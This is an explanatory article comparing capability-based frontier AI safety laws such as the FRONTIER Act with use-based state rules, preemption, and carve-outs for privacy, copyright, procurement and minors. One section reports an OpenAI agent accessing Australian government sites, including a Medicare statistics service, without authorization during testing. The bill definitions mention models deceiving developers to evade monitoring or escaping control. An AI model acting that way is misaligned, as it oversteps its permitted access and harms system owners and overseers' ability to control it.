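# Carve-outs from AI regulation: why privacy, copyright, procurement and application-specific rules fall outside capability-based safety laws

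## What is the difference between regulating an AI model's capability and regulating its use?

Laws on artificial intelligence fall into two broad kinds. A capability-based rule applies because a model is powerful. For example, a company that trains a large enough model must publish its plan for keeping the model from helping someone build a biological weapon, regardless of what its customers use the model for. A use-based rule applies because of what somebody does with an AI system, such as screening job applicants or answering medical questions, regardless of the system's size or cost.

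Capability-based law is new in the United States. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect at the start of 2026, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. As of December 2026, no federal statute is in force on the safety of frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious proposals in Congress. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the White House's safety accord with the leading AI companies is nonbinding.

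Much of the federal drafting so far comes from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. In June 2026 they released a 269-page discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, for feedback. In July they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act*, and in November Trahan published proposed revisions to it.

### What switches a rule on

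Legislators can tie an AI rule to the model's capability, the developer's size, the model's use, its audience, the kind of content it produces, or whether the customer is a government.

Capability is hard to measure in a way that a company's lawyers can check in advance, so the frontier bills use the amount of training computation as a stand-in. Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model that could only forecast the weather would presumably fall outside the definition, however much computation its training used.

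Duties can also depend on the developer's size, so two companies with equally powerful models may face different requirements. In the July bill, every frontier developer would publish a report on the capabilities and intended uses of each new frontier model. Larger developers, as measured by revenue and spending on AI development, would also publish and follow a safety plan and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it. The very largest would have to hire a licensed outside organization to judge whether their precautions were adequate, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. Duties are graded this way because tying coverage to heavy research spending lets smaller firms build products without federal paperwork, according to a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

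Rules that regulate use apply regardless of how powerful the model is. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes state laws that require documentation or a risk assessment before a company uses a system in hiring or another high-stakes setting. Rules based on audience mostly concern children. Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act, for example, is one of a group of state laws on chatbots and child safety. Rules based on content concern what the system produces. Texas's TRAIGA statute forbids companies from building an AI system for the purpose of making child sexual abuse material or unlawful deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated images or recordings of real people.

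Procurement rules differ from privacy, copyright and application-specific rules because the government acts as a customer. It puts conditions in a contract, and a company that dislikes them can decline the sale.

A rule triggered by a model's capability can have a remedy that restricts only its use. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model in an emergency, and the order could be limited to "particular purposes or uses" or to certain groups of people. The rule would still be capability-based, because the Secretary could issue an order only against the developer of a frontier model, and only on the ground that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe.

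### One chatbot in five situations

Suppose a large company sets out to build a general-purpose chatbot on a model above the computing threshold.

Rules based on a model's capability and size already apply while the company is training it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a firm would become a frontier developer once it had "initiated the training" of such a model, months before it had anything to sell. If thieves copied the model's weights (the numbers it learns during training), the company would have to report the theft even if no customer had ever used the model. Other laws can matter at this stage too, most obviously copyright, since the training data will include books and articles. But a copyright claim does not depend on how powerful the finished model is.

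Next the company sells access to a hospital. The company still has its duties as the builder of a frontier model, but new duties also apply, depending on what the hospital uses the chatbot for. Drafting appointment letters raises questions of patient privacy. Recommending a drug dose may also bring in the Food and Drug Administration's rules on medical devices, and a bad recommendation may lead to a malpractice suit. The same would be true if the hospital had bought a much weaker model. The White House wants to keep this arrangement. Its nonbinding March 2026 policy framework advised Congress to rely on existing agencies with expertise in each sector instead of creating a new AI regulator, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Administration Releases National AI Policy Framework*.

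If a 14-year-old then opens the consumer version at home, the user's age determines which rules apply, and most of the AI-specific law comes from the states. The Future of Privacy Forum counted five major federal chatbot bills around the time of the June draft, all still proposals. Congress has been slow with AI bills generally. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the 11 bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by September 17. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have left this area to the states, including laws on age verification, parental controls and content that encourages self-harm.

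In the teenager's case, too, a rule that applies because a child is using the product may require changes to the model itself. State chatbot laws typically put their duties on whoever operates the service, but *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that some of these duties could realistically be met only by changing how the model is trained or fine-tuned (trained further on selected examples).

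Someone else asks the chatbot for a fake nude picture of a classmate. The content of the picture is what matters here. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed on May 19, 2025, is the only enacted law in a selective tracker of federal AI legislation from the law firm Steptoe (2026). It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including computer-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove such images on request. Its criminal provisions cover publishing an image or threatening to, so they largely don't apply to one that nobody shares. The Texas statute applies earlier, because it bans building a system to make such images. Neither law depends on a computing threshold. A small image generator on a home computer raises the same problem as a frontier model, and may well raise a worse one, because no company monitors its output.

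Finally, a state agency buys the chatbot to help its staff handle benefit claims. As a buyer, the state can ask any vendor, large or small, for test results, security measures or records of how the system reached its answers. The July bill would have preserved that power by protecting state rules on "the procurement or use of AI systems by State governments." Once the software is running, the agency is also a user, and if it lets the chatbot influence who receives benefits, rules about that use may apply to the agency itself.

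These rules apply cumulatively. A developer that sells its model to a hospital still has the duties that began with training, and a developer that meets every frontier requirement must still comply with any rule about minors that applies to it.

### Who owes the duty, and to which government

The company that trains the chatbot is its developer. The hospital is a deployer, meaning an organization that offers an AI system to others or uses it in a product or service. A single company can be both, and the large AI companies generally are, since they run their own chatbots on their own models. For the purpose of deciding which state laws would survive, the FRONTIER Act treated a firm as a developer unless it was "solely a deployer." Its definition of a developer covers any entity that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" a model, so a hospital that retrained its own copy on patient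 records might count as one.

Both the states and the federal government can regulate either company. States have broad authority to protect health, safety and consumers. Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists, and the useful one for AI is the power to regulate commerce between the states and with other countries. That is why the phrase "interstate or foreign commerce" appears throughout the July bill's definitions.

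The Constitution's Supremacy Clause gives federal law priority over conflicting state law, and the displacement of state law is called preemption. The Congressional Research Service primer *Federal Preemption* distinguishes two forms. In express preemption, the federal statute or regulation contains language displacing state law. In implied preemption, courts infer from a federal law's structure and purpose that Congress meant to displace state law. A federal AI law with no preemption clause could therefore still displace some state laws.

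Preemption also varies in how much it leaves to the states. A federal floor sets a minimum and lets states demand more. ChangeLab Solutions, a public-health law group, gives the Clean Water Act as an example, since it displaces state pollution standards weaker than the federal one and allows stronger ones. According to a guide from Duke University (2022), a statute creates a floor by combining an express preemption clause with a clause that protects stricter state laws. A federal ceiling sets a limit that states may not exceed.

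The June draft would have given developers 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, the same as California's law, while New York and Illinois require a report within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If Congress enacted the 15-day deadline as a floor, the 72-hour deadlines would stand, and a company operating in all three states would in practice have to meet them. If it were a ceiling, New York and Illinois would lose their shorter deadlines, and developers could report more slowly than those states now require.

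Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, objects to the June draft for this reason. It "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling," Haworth told the Washington Examiner in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. A September letter to Senate leaders from a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked for a strong federal floor that states could add to. Sentiment in Congress has moved in that direction, and none of the three proposals now pending would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift.

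Even the bills that preempted state AI laws made an exception for generally applicable law, which binds everyone and does not single out AI. A salesman who lies to a hospital about what a chatbot can do commits fraud, just as he would if he were selling an X-ray machine. A developer or hospital whose carelessness injures a patient may be liable for negligence. But a statute about chatbots is not generally applicable, even if its terms are mild. A state that wants to keep such a statute under a preemptive federal law needs some other ground.

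### Two different things called a carve-out

When a politician or a company says that a bill "carves out" privacy, the phrase can mean either of two things. It may mean a scope limit: the federal law imposes no duty on that subject. Drafters often create a scope limit by leaving a subject out, so there may be no sentence in the bill to point to. Or it may mean a savings clause, which is text protecting certain state laws from displacement. A scope limit tells a company what the federal law does not require of it. A savings clause tells a state which of its own laws it can go on enforcing. (The state needs that protection only where the preemption clause would otherwise reach its law.)

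The June draft of the Great American AI Act treats the two kinds of regulation differently. Its 45 sections range from frontier safety to liquid cooling for computers, but no section heading concerns consumer privacy. Section 121 would nonetheless have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. According to Broadband Breakfast (2026), states would keep their power to regulate the use of AI systems but lose their power to regulate how companies build them.

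Bullock concludes that the draft would almost certainly have displaced some privacy regulations under the California Consumer Privacy Act, those affecting "automated decisionmaking technology," meaning software that makes decisions about people or helps to make them. Courts would probably look at what a state rule does in practice, Bullock argues, so a privacy rule would count as a rule on development if companies could realistically obey it only by changing how they build a model. The draft never became law, and Bullock acknowledges that commentators disagree about the clause's reach. If Bullock is right, the draft would have removed part of California's privacy law without putting a federal rule in its place.

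A federal law can also cover a subject and still preserve state rules on it. The Clean Water Act imposes federal duties on water pollution but lets states set stricter standards. The July text of the FRONTIER Act combined the two kinds of carve-out on the protection of minors. It set no child-safety standard of its own and expressly preserved the states' power to set theirs.

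## How does a capability-based safety law decide which models and harms it covers?

Most of the FRONTIER Act's scope limits come from its definitions. The bill defines a class of models, a class of developers and a class of harms, and its safety duties apply only within those definitions. The July text has no explicit exemption for copyright or consumer privacy, so a company's lawyers would check a particular harm against each definition to find out whether its safety plan has to address it.

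### Which models count

The text before the U.S. House of Representatives covers only foundation models, which rules out narrow systems. The model must also be "made available or used" in interstate or foreign commerce. Because of the word "used," a model that a company keeps for its own engineers can qualify.

The compute threshold is 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. A data center running at 10^20 operations a second would reach it in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. The count includes later training as well as the original run. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and the training process rewards good results. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model over the threshold even though neither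 stage exceeds it alone. Without this rule, a developer could avoid coverage by dividing the training into stages.

The wording is less clear about someone who starts from another company's model. It counts fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model." If a university downloads a frontier model and trains it a little further, the July text can be read to mean either that the university must include the computation used to train the original model, which would make it a frontier developer, or that it must count only its own.

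A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the compute threshold by regulation, along with the financial thresholds that sort developers into tiers. The bill gives the official no power to lower them, so only Congress could extend the law to a dangerous model that fell below the compute threshold, at 5 × 10^25 operations for example. Every two years the Under Secretary would decide whether an increase was warranted, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency," among other things. This is a little odd, because better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

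### What each tier of developer must do

Every frontier developer has the basic duties, and its revenue and spending on AI development determine whether it has more. The bill measures both over the previous 36 months, includes those of the developer's affiliates, and recalculates them on the first day of every month.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties |
| --- | --- | --- |
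| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | All of the above; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly compliance audit; send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use; register and disclose major owners |
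| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | All of the above; retain a licensed verification organization, which reports at least every six months; respond in writing to its recommendations within 14 days |

A developer must meet both financial tests to move up a tier. The lower revenue test is easy to pass, since $50 million over three years averages less than $17 million a year. But a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier, with no duty to write a safety framework, unless its affiliates brought in enough revenue.

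The transparency report includes the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions, and the results of any catastrophic-risk assessment made under the developer's framework, or safety plan. The framework must explain how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects the weights, and how it uses its risk assessments to decide whether to release a model or use it internally.

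The yearly audit checks only whether a company followed its own framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass by following it. The verification organization applies a stricter test by judging whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This test counts benefits of any kind, from medical research to faster office work, but counts only catastrophic risks. A model that regularly exposed private information would do no worse on it than one that never did.

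Critical safety incidents, which every frontier developer must report, come in four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to the model's weights, alters them or copies them.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm.
- The developer loses control of the model.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

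If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also report it to a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. A developer that breaks these rules could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as a new violation.

### Which harms count as catastrophic

Nearly all of these duties depend on the term "catastrophic risk." The definition combines a test of severity with a test of what the model does. On severity, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm has to come from a single incident. (The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan rounds this to "50+," but under the bill's wording 50 deaths would be one too few.)

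In that incident, the model must do at least one of the following:

- It gives help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- It acts with no meaningful human oversight, and what it does is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or of a user.

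Property includes "tangible or intangible property" but not the lost value of equity, so a fall in a company's share price after an AI accident would not count toward the billion dollars. The definition also excludes risk from information that anyone could find in much the same form outside a foundation model, from lawful activity by the federal government, and from a combination of programs if the frontier model did not materially contribute to the harm.

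### Four harms that fall outside

No court has interpreted the bill, so the results below are based on a reading of the July text. Each case involves a developer in the top tier.

Suppose a company copies several million books to train a frontier model, and the authors sue for $2 billion. The model passes the compute test, and a copyright can count as property because the term includes intangible property. The authors would have some trouble showing $2 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property," because they still own their copyrights and the sum in a lawsuit is not a measurement of damage. They might also struggle to present months of copying as a single incident. Even if they managed both, the law still wouldn't cover the copying, because the company's employees did it before there was a finished model to do anything. The copying also gave no help with a weapon, and no model evaded anyone's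 control.

That leaves theft, which helps the authors less than it seems to. The bill covers theft only where the model commits it with no meaningful human oversight, and a developer's lawyers would first point out that employees chose the training data. Copyright infringement may also not be theft at all. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), a man had shipped bootleg Elvis Presley records across state lines, and the Supreme Court reversed his convictions under a federal law on transporting stolen property. The Court reasoned that an infringer does not take physical control of a copyright or wholly deprive the owner of its use, so infringement does not fit easily with theft. *Dowling* interpreted a different statute, though, and the FRONTIER Act does not define theft, so a court could in principle read the word more broadly.

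A harder case would be an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) that broke into a publisher's servers without supervision and copied the entire catalog. The break-in would be a cyberattack, so it would meet the conduct test whether or not a court considered the copying theft. Coverage would then depend on whether the publisher had lost more than $1 billion in property.

Suppose that a developer leaves a database unprotected and strangers copy the private conversations of 40 million customers. This also fails the conduct test, because the leak came from a careless server setting and not from anything the model did. It may fail the severity test too, since the customers still have their records and the company's spending on notices and settlements is not obviously damage to property. If a criminal had used the model to write new malware for the theft, that could count as help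 with a cyber weapon, and coverage would then depend on the billion-dollar test. The incident-reporting rule likewise would give the company 72 hours to tell the government if strangers copied the model's weights, but this bill would not require a report if they copied only the customers' conversations.

A biased hiring tool may fall outside the law because a program trained only to rank résumés is not a foundation model. If a vendor built the tool on a frontier chatbot, the chatbot's developer would still owe its usual duties. But the severity test would exclude the harm, even if the tool unfairly rejected a million applicants, because losing a job offer is not a death, a serious injury or damage to property.

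The chatbot that encourages a teenager's self-harm comes closer to being covered, because the definition is about death and serious injury. But one teenager is far short of the 51 people required, and if 60 teenagers came to harm in 60 separate conversations, the developer would say that these were 60 incidents. The families might answer that a single faulty update caused all of them. They would have had an easier argument under the June draft of the Great American AI Act, whose definition had no single-incident requirement, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted, but the July bill added one. Even if the families won on that point, they would still need to show that the chatbot's words fall under the listed conduct. Encouraging someone to self-harm is not a cyberattack or help with a weapon, and a court would have to read "murder" or "assault" very broadly to include it.

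### An agent in a government data portal

In June 2026, OpenAI's models accessed Australian government websites without authorization during internal training and evaluation, according to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). One was a reporting service for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach* that the agent was on a test run that involved researching public spending on medicines. The agent reached aggregate health statistics and file names. OpenAI had no indication that the agent had reached anyone's personal details, though investigators were still working out everything it had done.

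If the model was over the compute threshold, the incident meets more of the definition than the other four harms do. An agent that enters a government system without permission has arguably carried out a cyberattack, which the bill does not define. OpenAI might reply that its staff provided meaningful human oversight by running the test, but it would then have to explain why they did not stop the agent.

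The severity test excludes the harm because nobody was hurt and a set of aggregate statistics is not worth a billion dollars. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but its direct implications "minor," according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Still, catastrophic risk depends on what a model could do, and the damage so far is only evidence of that. Albanese made a similar point when he warned that there might be more serious implications in other areas. A developer whose agent has broken into a statistics site has good reason to ask whether the agent could also break into a power grid's control system. If it could, that risk might well meet the definition even though the original intrusion does not, and the company's framework would have to address it.

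The developer might also have to report the incident. Loss of control is a critical safety incident under the July bill, with no minimum amount of damage. The 72-hour deadline would start when the company had enough information to reasonably believe it had lost control of the model. But the bill does not define loss of control either, so a company could argue that it never lost control of an agent it could switch off. The report would go to the US Commerce Department, and the bill would not require the developer to tell the website's owner or a foreign government. Information Age reported that the Australian government did not hear about the June breach until September.

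The EU's AI Act has a similar weakness. It also requires developers of frontier models to report incidents, but the duty depends on one contested definition, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. OpenAI has not said whether it reported the Australian breach to the EU's AI Office, and LawAI suggests this may be partly because the scope of the duty is legally uncertain.

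Australia's government has since announced plans for an AI safety regulator that could penalize companies for failing to notify it "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider reforms to the criminal law. One suggested reform would make it an offense for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct that its model then engages in. This offense could cover an intrusion like this one without proof of a billion dollars in damage.

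### The three state laws

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in late September 2025, and Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, called it the first state law aimed specifically at advanced AI systems. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois with SB 315. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act was meant to displace these laws, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

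The July bill borrows heavily from the three states' laws. The Future of Privacy Forum found that all three set the threshold at 10^26 operations and require the catastrophic harm to arise from a single incident. California's severity test also uses the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. State law would probably treat the copyright claim, the data leak, the hiring tool and the self-harm case the same way as the bill.

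The Medicare intrusion might not qualify as a critical safety incident under state laws. Their definitions generally require actual harm, such as a death, an injury or lost property, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If an agent escaped its developer's control but caused no such harm, the developer would probably not have to report it unless the agent had also deceived the developer. The July bill is broader on this point than the state laws it would have replaced.

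Some duties also differ. The July bill replaces the June draft's 15-day deadline for incident reports with the 72-hour deadline used in New York and Illinois. Like those two states, it also requires large developers to disclose their owners, which the June draft did not. Illinois requires large developers to undergo independent audits but has no system for licensing the auditors. Virginia considered a licensing system but settled for a study of one.

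California and Illinois protect employees who report safety problems and require developers to give them an internal channel for anonymous reports, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The July bill has no section on whistleblowers. California allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois allow up to $3 million for repeat violations. The July bill's maximum is lower but applies again for every day a violation continues, so the penalties are hard to compare directly.

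CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* sees an emerging consensus on making developers write and publish safety frameworks, and counts bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of it. Agreement is weaker on how much further the law should go. The American Enterprise Institute report defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future regulation without halting the technology's development. On that view, a narrow definition of harm is easier to defend because the first law does not have to cover everything.

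Besides SB 53, California's legislature passed a series of more targeted measures on AI use and AI developers (Center Forward, 2026). These include AB 853, on AI transparency, which Newsom signed in October 2025.

### Where the 10^26 figure came from

The compute threshold predates all of these laws and comes from the Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order directed the Commerce Department to collect information from companies building "dual-use" foundation models, meaning models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The companies would report their training plans, how they protected the model weights, and their safety test results.

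The order told the Secretary of Commerce to define which models companies must report and to update that definition regularly. Until then, companies would report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second. The Secretary could have raised or lowered these figures. The July bill turned the interim figure for general models into a minimum that the regulator can only raise, and it has no separate threshold for biology. A model trained only on DNA sequences would probably fail the bill's first test anyway, because its training data would not be "broad."

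The order also gave three examples of dangerous capabilities: making it much easier for non-experts to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks; and evading human control through deception. The July bill's list of conduct includes close counterparts to all three. Its main addition is the clause on serious crimes that a model commits without human oversight.

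President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators kept one part of it, the compute threshold. The order dealt with privacy, intellectual property and the government's own use of AI in separate sections from the reporting rules for powerful models, and those three sections had no compute threshold. On copyright, the head of the patent office was to consult the Copyright Office and recommend possible executive actions to the president, including on the use of copyrighted works in training. The FRONTIER Act's duties correspond only to the order's rules for powerful models.

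## What have federal proposals since 2025 left to the states, and why did the list change?

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing almost any AI-specific law for ten years. Eighteen months later, Trahan published revisions to the FRONTIER Act that would leave stronger state laws in place. The table shows what each of the main proposals from that period would have done to state law.

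| Proposal | State laws it would displace | State laws it would spare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| House moratorium, May 2025 (ten years) | Nearly all laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions | Laws that treat AI like other technology, make AI easier to deploy, or carry criminal penalties |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 (five years) | Similar laws, in states that accepted new federal broadband money | Also laws on child safety, deceptive practices, and a person's name, image and voice, if they did not burden AI unduly |
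| Executive Order 14365, December 2025 | None directly; it orders lawsuits, funding conditions and a recommendation to Congress | In the recommendation only: child safety, data-center infrastructure, state procurement and use |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Rules on AI development, undue burdens on AI use, and penalties on developers for other people's unlawful acts | Generally applicable laws, zoning, and rules on a state's own use of AI |
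| Sen. Blackburn's draft, March 2026 | Some state AI laws, including rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk | Some consumer-protection powers |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 (three years) | Laws specifically regulating AI model development | Generally applicable laws, common-law claims, and laws on AI use or deployment |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Developer duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting | Generally applicable laws, rules on use, protection of minors, state procurement and use |
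| Trahan's revisions, November 2026 | No stronger state laws | State laws that go further than the federal minimum |

### The 2025 moratorium

The House put the moratorium into its budget bill, which it passed by a single vote on May 22, 2025. The moratorium did not distinguish between building a model and using one. A state law on how employers use AI to screen résumés would have been as unenforceable as a law on frontier safety plans, and the bill had no federal rule to replace either. State child safety and privacy laws had no specific exemption, so they would have remained enforceable only if they fit a general exception, for example by treating AI products the same as other products.

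Senate Republicans planned to pass the budget bill through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but restricts provisions that have little to do with the budget. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. A state that took a share of $500 million in new broadband money would have to pause its AI laws.

Much of the opposition came from state officials, including Republicans. In May, 40 attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the House version. In June, 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium. Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media also campaigned against it.

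At the end of June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed on a compromise that cut the pause to five years and exempted several kinds of law, including laws on child safety online and on the use of a person's name, image or voice. The exemption for voices mattered in Tennessee, which had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI imitation. But even an exempt law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A law requiring chatbots to check users' ages would have been on the exempt list, but a company could still have argued that the checks cost too much.

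Blackburn withdrew from the deal almost immediately, saying the provision could let technology companies keep exploiting children. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Supporters of preemption tried again late in the year with the annual defense bill and failed.

### Executive Order 14365 and its exemptions

On December 11, 2025, President Trump issued Executive Order 14365, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Section 8 tells two White House advisers to draft a recommendation for a federal law that preempts conflicting state AI laws. The recommendation may not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, on data centers and computing infrastructure, or on a state's own procurement and use of AI. The infrastructure exemption does not cover generally applicable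 permitting reforms. The list ends with "other topics as shall be determined," so the White House could add to it.

Those exemptions bind only the people writing the recommendation. None of them appears in the parts of the order that act against state laws now:

- The attorney general must set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of "minimally burdensome" regulation.
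- The Commerce Department must publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days, and may refer laws to the task force.
- Commerce must also make states with laws on the list ineligible for certain money from the federal broadband program, as far as federal law allows.
- Other agencies must consider whether they can attach similar conditions to their discretionary grants. A state that already had such a law could qualify by agreeing not to enforce it while it received the money.

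If a state required chatbot companies to verify their users' ages, the two advisers could not propose a federal law to displace that statute. The task force could still sue the state, perhaps arguing that the statute interferes with interstate commerce, and Commerce could list it as onerous and withhold broadband money. Officials might well choose other targets, since the order's opening section also calls for a national framework that protects children, but the exemption would not require them to.

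The broadband condition resembles the one the Senate removed from the budget bill five months earlier. The administration would apply the new condition to money that Congress had already approved, which is presumably why the order limits it to what existing law allows.

The order is also meant to create federal rules that state laws could conflict with. An executive order of this kind instructs federal officials but does not itself repeal state laws, and because no federal AI safety statute is in force, the task force has little AI-specific federal law to cite in court. The order therefore tells the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models. It also tells the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts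 state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs, though a court would not have to accept that explanation.

The attorney general created the task force in January 2026, and the White House published its legislative recommendations in March. CSIS found that states kept advancing and enacting AI laws despite the order, the recommendations, and the threat of lawsuits and lost funding. Illinois lawmakers passed SB 315 in May, about five months after Trump signed the order, according to the Washington Examiner.

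### The argument about a patchwork

The main argument for preemption is that 50 states will write 50 sets of rules. The order describes this as a particular problem for start-ups. If complying with each state's AI law cost a hypothetical $50,000 a year, complying in every state would cost $2.5 million. That could put a ten-person firm out of business but would barely affect a company that spends billions on AI.

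AI companies have made the same case. In its March 2025 submission to the White House, OpenAI complained of hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures and asked for federal relief from them in return for voluntary cooperation with the government. Some Democrats also accept the argument. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters of California, a cosponsor, praised the bill for setting uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state" patchwork.

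The cost argument is weak against the frontier laws, because few start-ups train models with more than 10^26 operations. The three state laws are also fairly similar, and a company can often satisfy all of them by meeting the strictest version of each duty. The argument is stronger against a law such as California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) on the June draft objected that AB 2013 has no size threshold, so start-ups and open-source developers must comply as well as the largest laboratories.

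A different argument is that the federal government should decide. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it across the country, so a California rule on training can determine what customers in Texas get. The White House's *National Policy Framework* (2026) calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with implications for foreign policy and national security. This argument applies to frontier models, however rich their developers are. It is much less persuasive for uses of AI. When an Ohio hospital uses a chatbot to advise Ohio patients, Ohio has an obvious interest in regulating that use. That may help explain why both the June draft and the July bill would have restricted state rules on developers while leaving the states most of their power over use.

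The order also argues that a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination may force models to give false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. This complaint has little to do with a patchwork of state laws, because if it were true, it would be a problem even if Colorado were the only state with an AI law.

The states reply that Congress has not passed the national standard meant to replace their laws, and that AI is changing too quickly for them to wait. On June 16, 2026, 203 state legislators (104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent) asked Congress to remove preemption from the Great American AI Act draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze would keep legislators from acting while the technology advanced. The next day, a coalition of Massachusetts groups, including Common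 Cause Massachusetts and the Disability Law Center, wrote to Trahan that regulators were already falling behind and that a three-year pause would be dangerous.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. A strict federal law would end the patchwork as effectively as a weak one, so wanting uniformity does not settle how much protection the law should give. The 2025 moratorium offered states no federal protection in exchange for their laws, while the 2026 bills offered some.

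### What the White House and Sen. Blackburn proposed in 2026

The March 2026 framework is a short list of recommendations on seven subjects: children, communities, intellectual property, free speech, innovation, the workforce and preemption. Much of it concerns uses of AI. For example, the White House asked Congress to strengthen enforcement against AI impersonation scams and to require services likely to attract minors to reduce the risks of sexual exploitation and self-harm. On copyright, it advised Congress to let the courts decide whether training on protected works is lawful.

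The part on preemption went further than the June draft later did. The White House wanted to bar states from regulating AI development at all, from "unduly" burdening the use of AI for anything that would be lawful without AI, and from penalizing developers when someone else uses their models to break the law.

The limit on burdening AI use could displace many state laws that regulate particular uses of AI. Landlords may lawfully compare tenants' applications by hand. If a state required them to pay for a yearly bias audit before using software for this, a landlord could argue that the state had burdened a lawful activity because it involved AI. The state would answer that the burden was not undue, and the framework gives no test for deciding who is right.

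The list of exemptions also changed between December and March. State procurement stayed on it, and the White House specified that this includes AI that states use in policing and public schools. The exemption for data-center infrastructure became one for zoning laws, which determine where a company can build.

The wording on children became narrower, or at least less clear. The executive order had exempted "child safety protections" without qualification. The framework would preserve states' generally applicable laws, "including particular laws to protect children," and gives a ban on child sexual abuse material as an example. A state that had written a statute specifically for chatbots could not be sure that the framework would preserve it.

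Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who had helped defeat the moratorium, was also working on a federal bill. A summary from her office, circulating by December 2025, described duties for large frontier developers much like those in the state laws, with regular reports to the Department of Homeland Security. The bill would also preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

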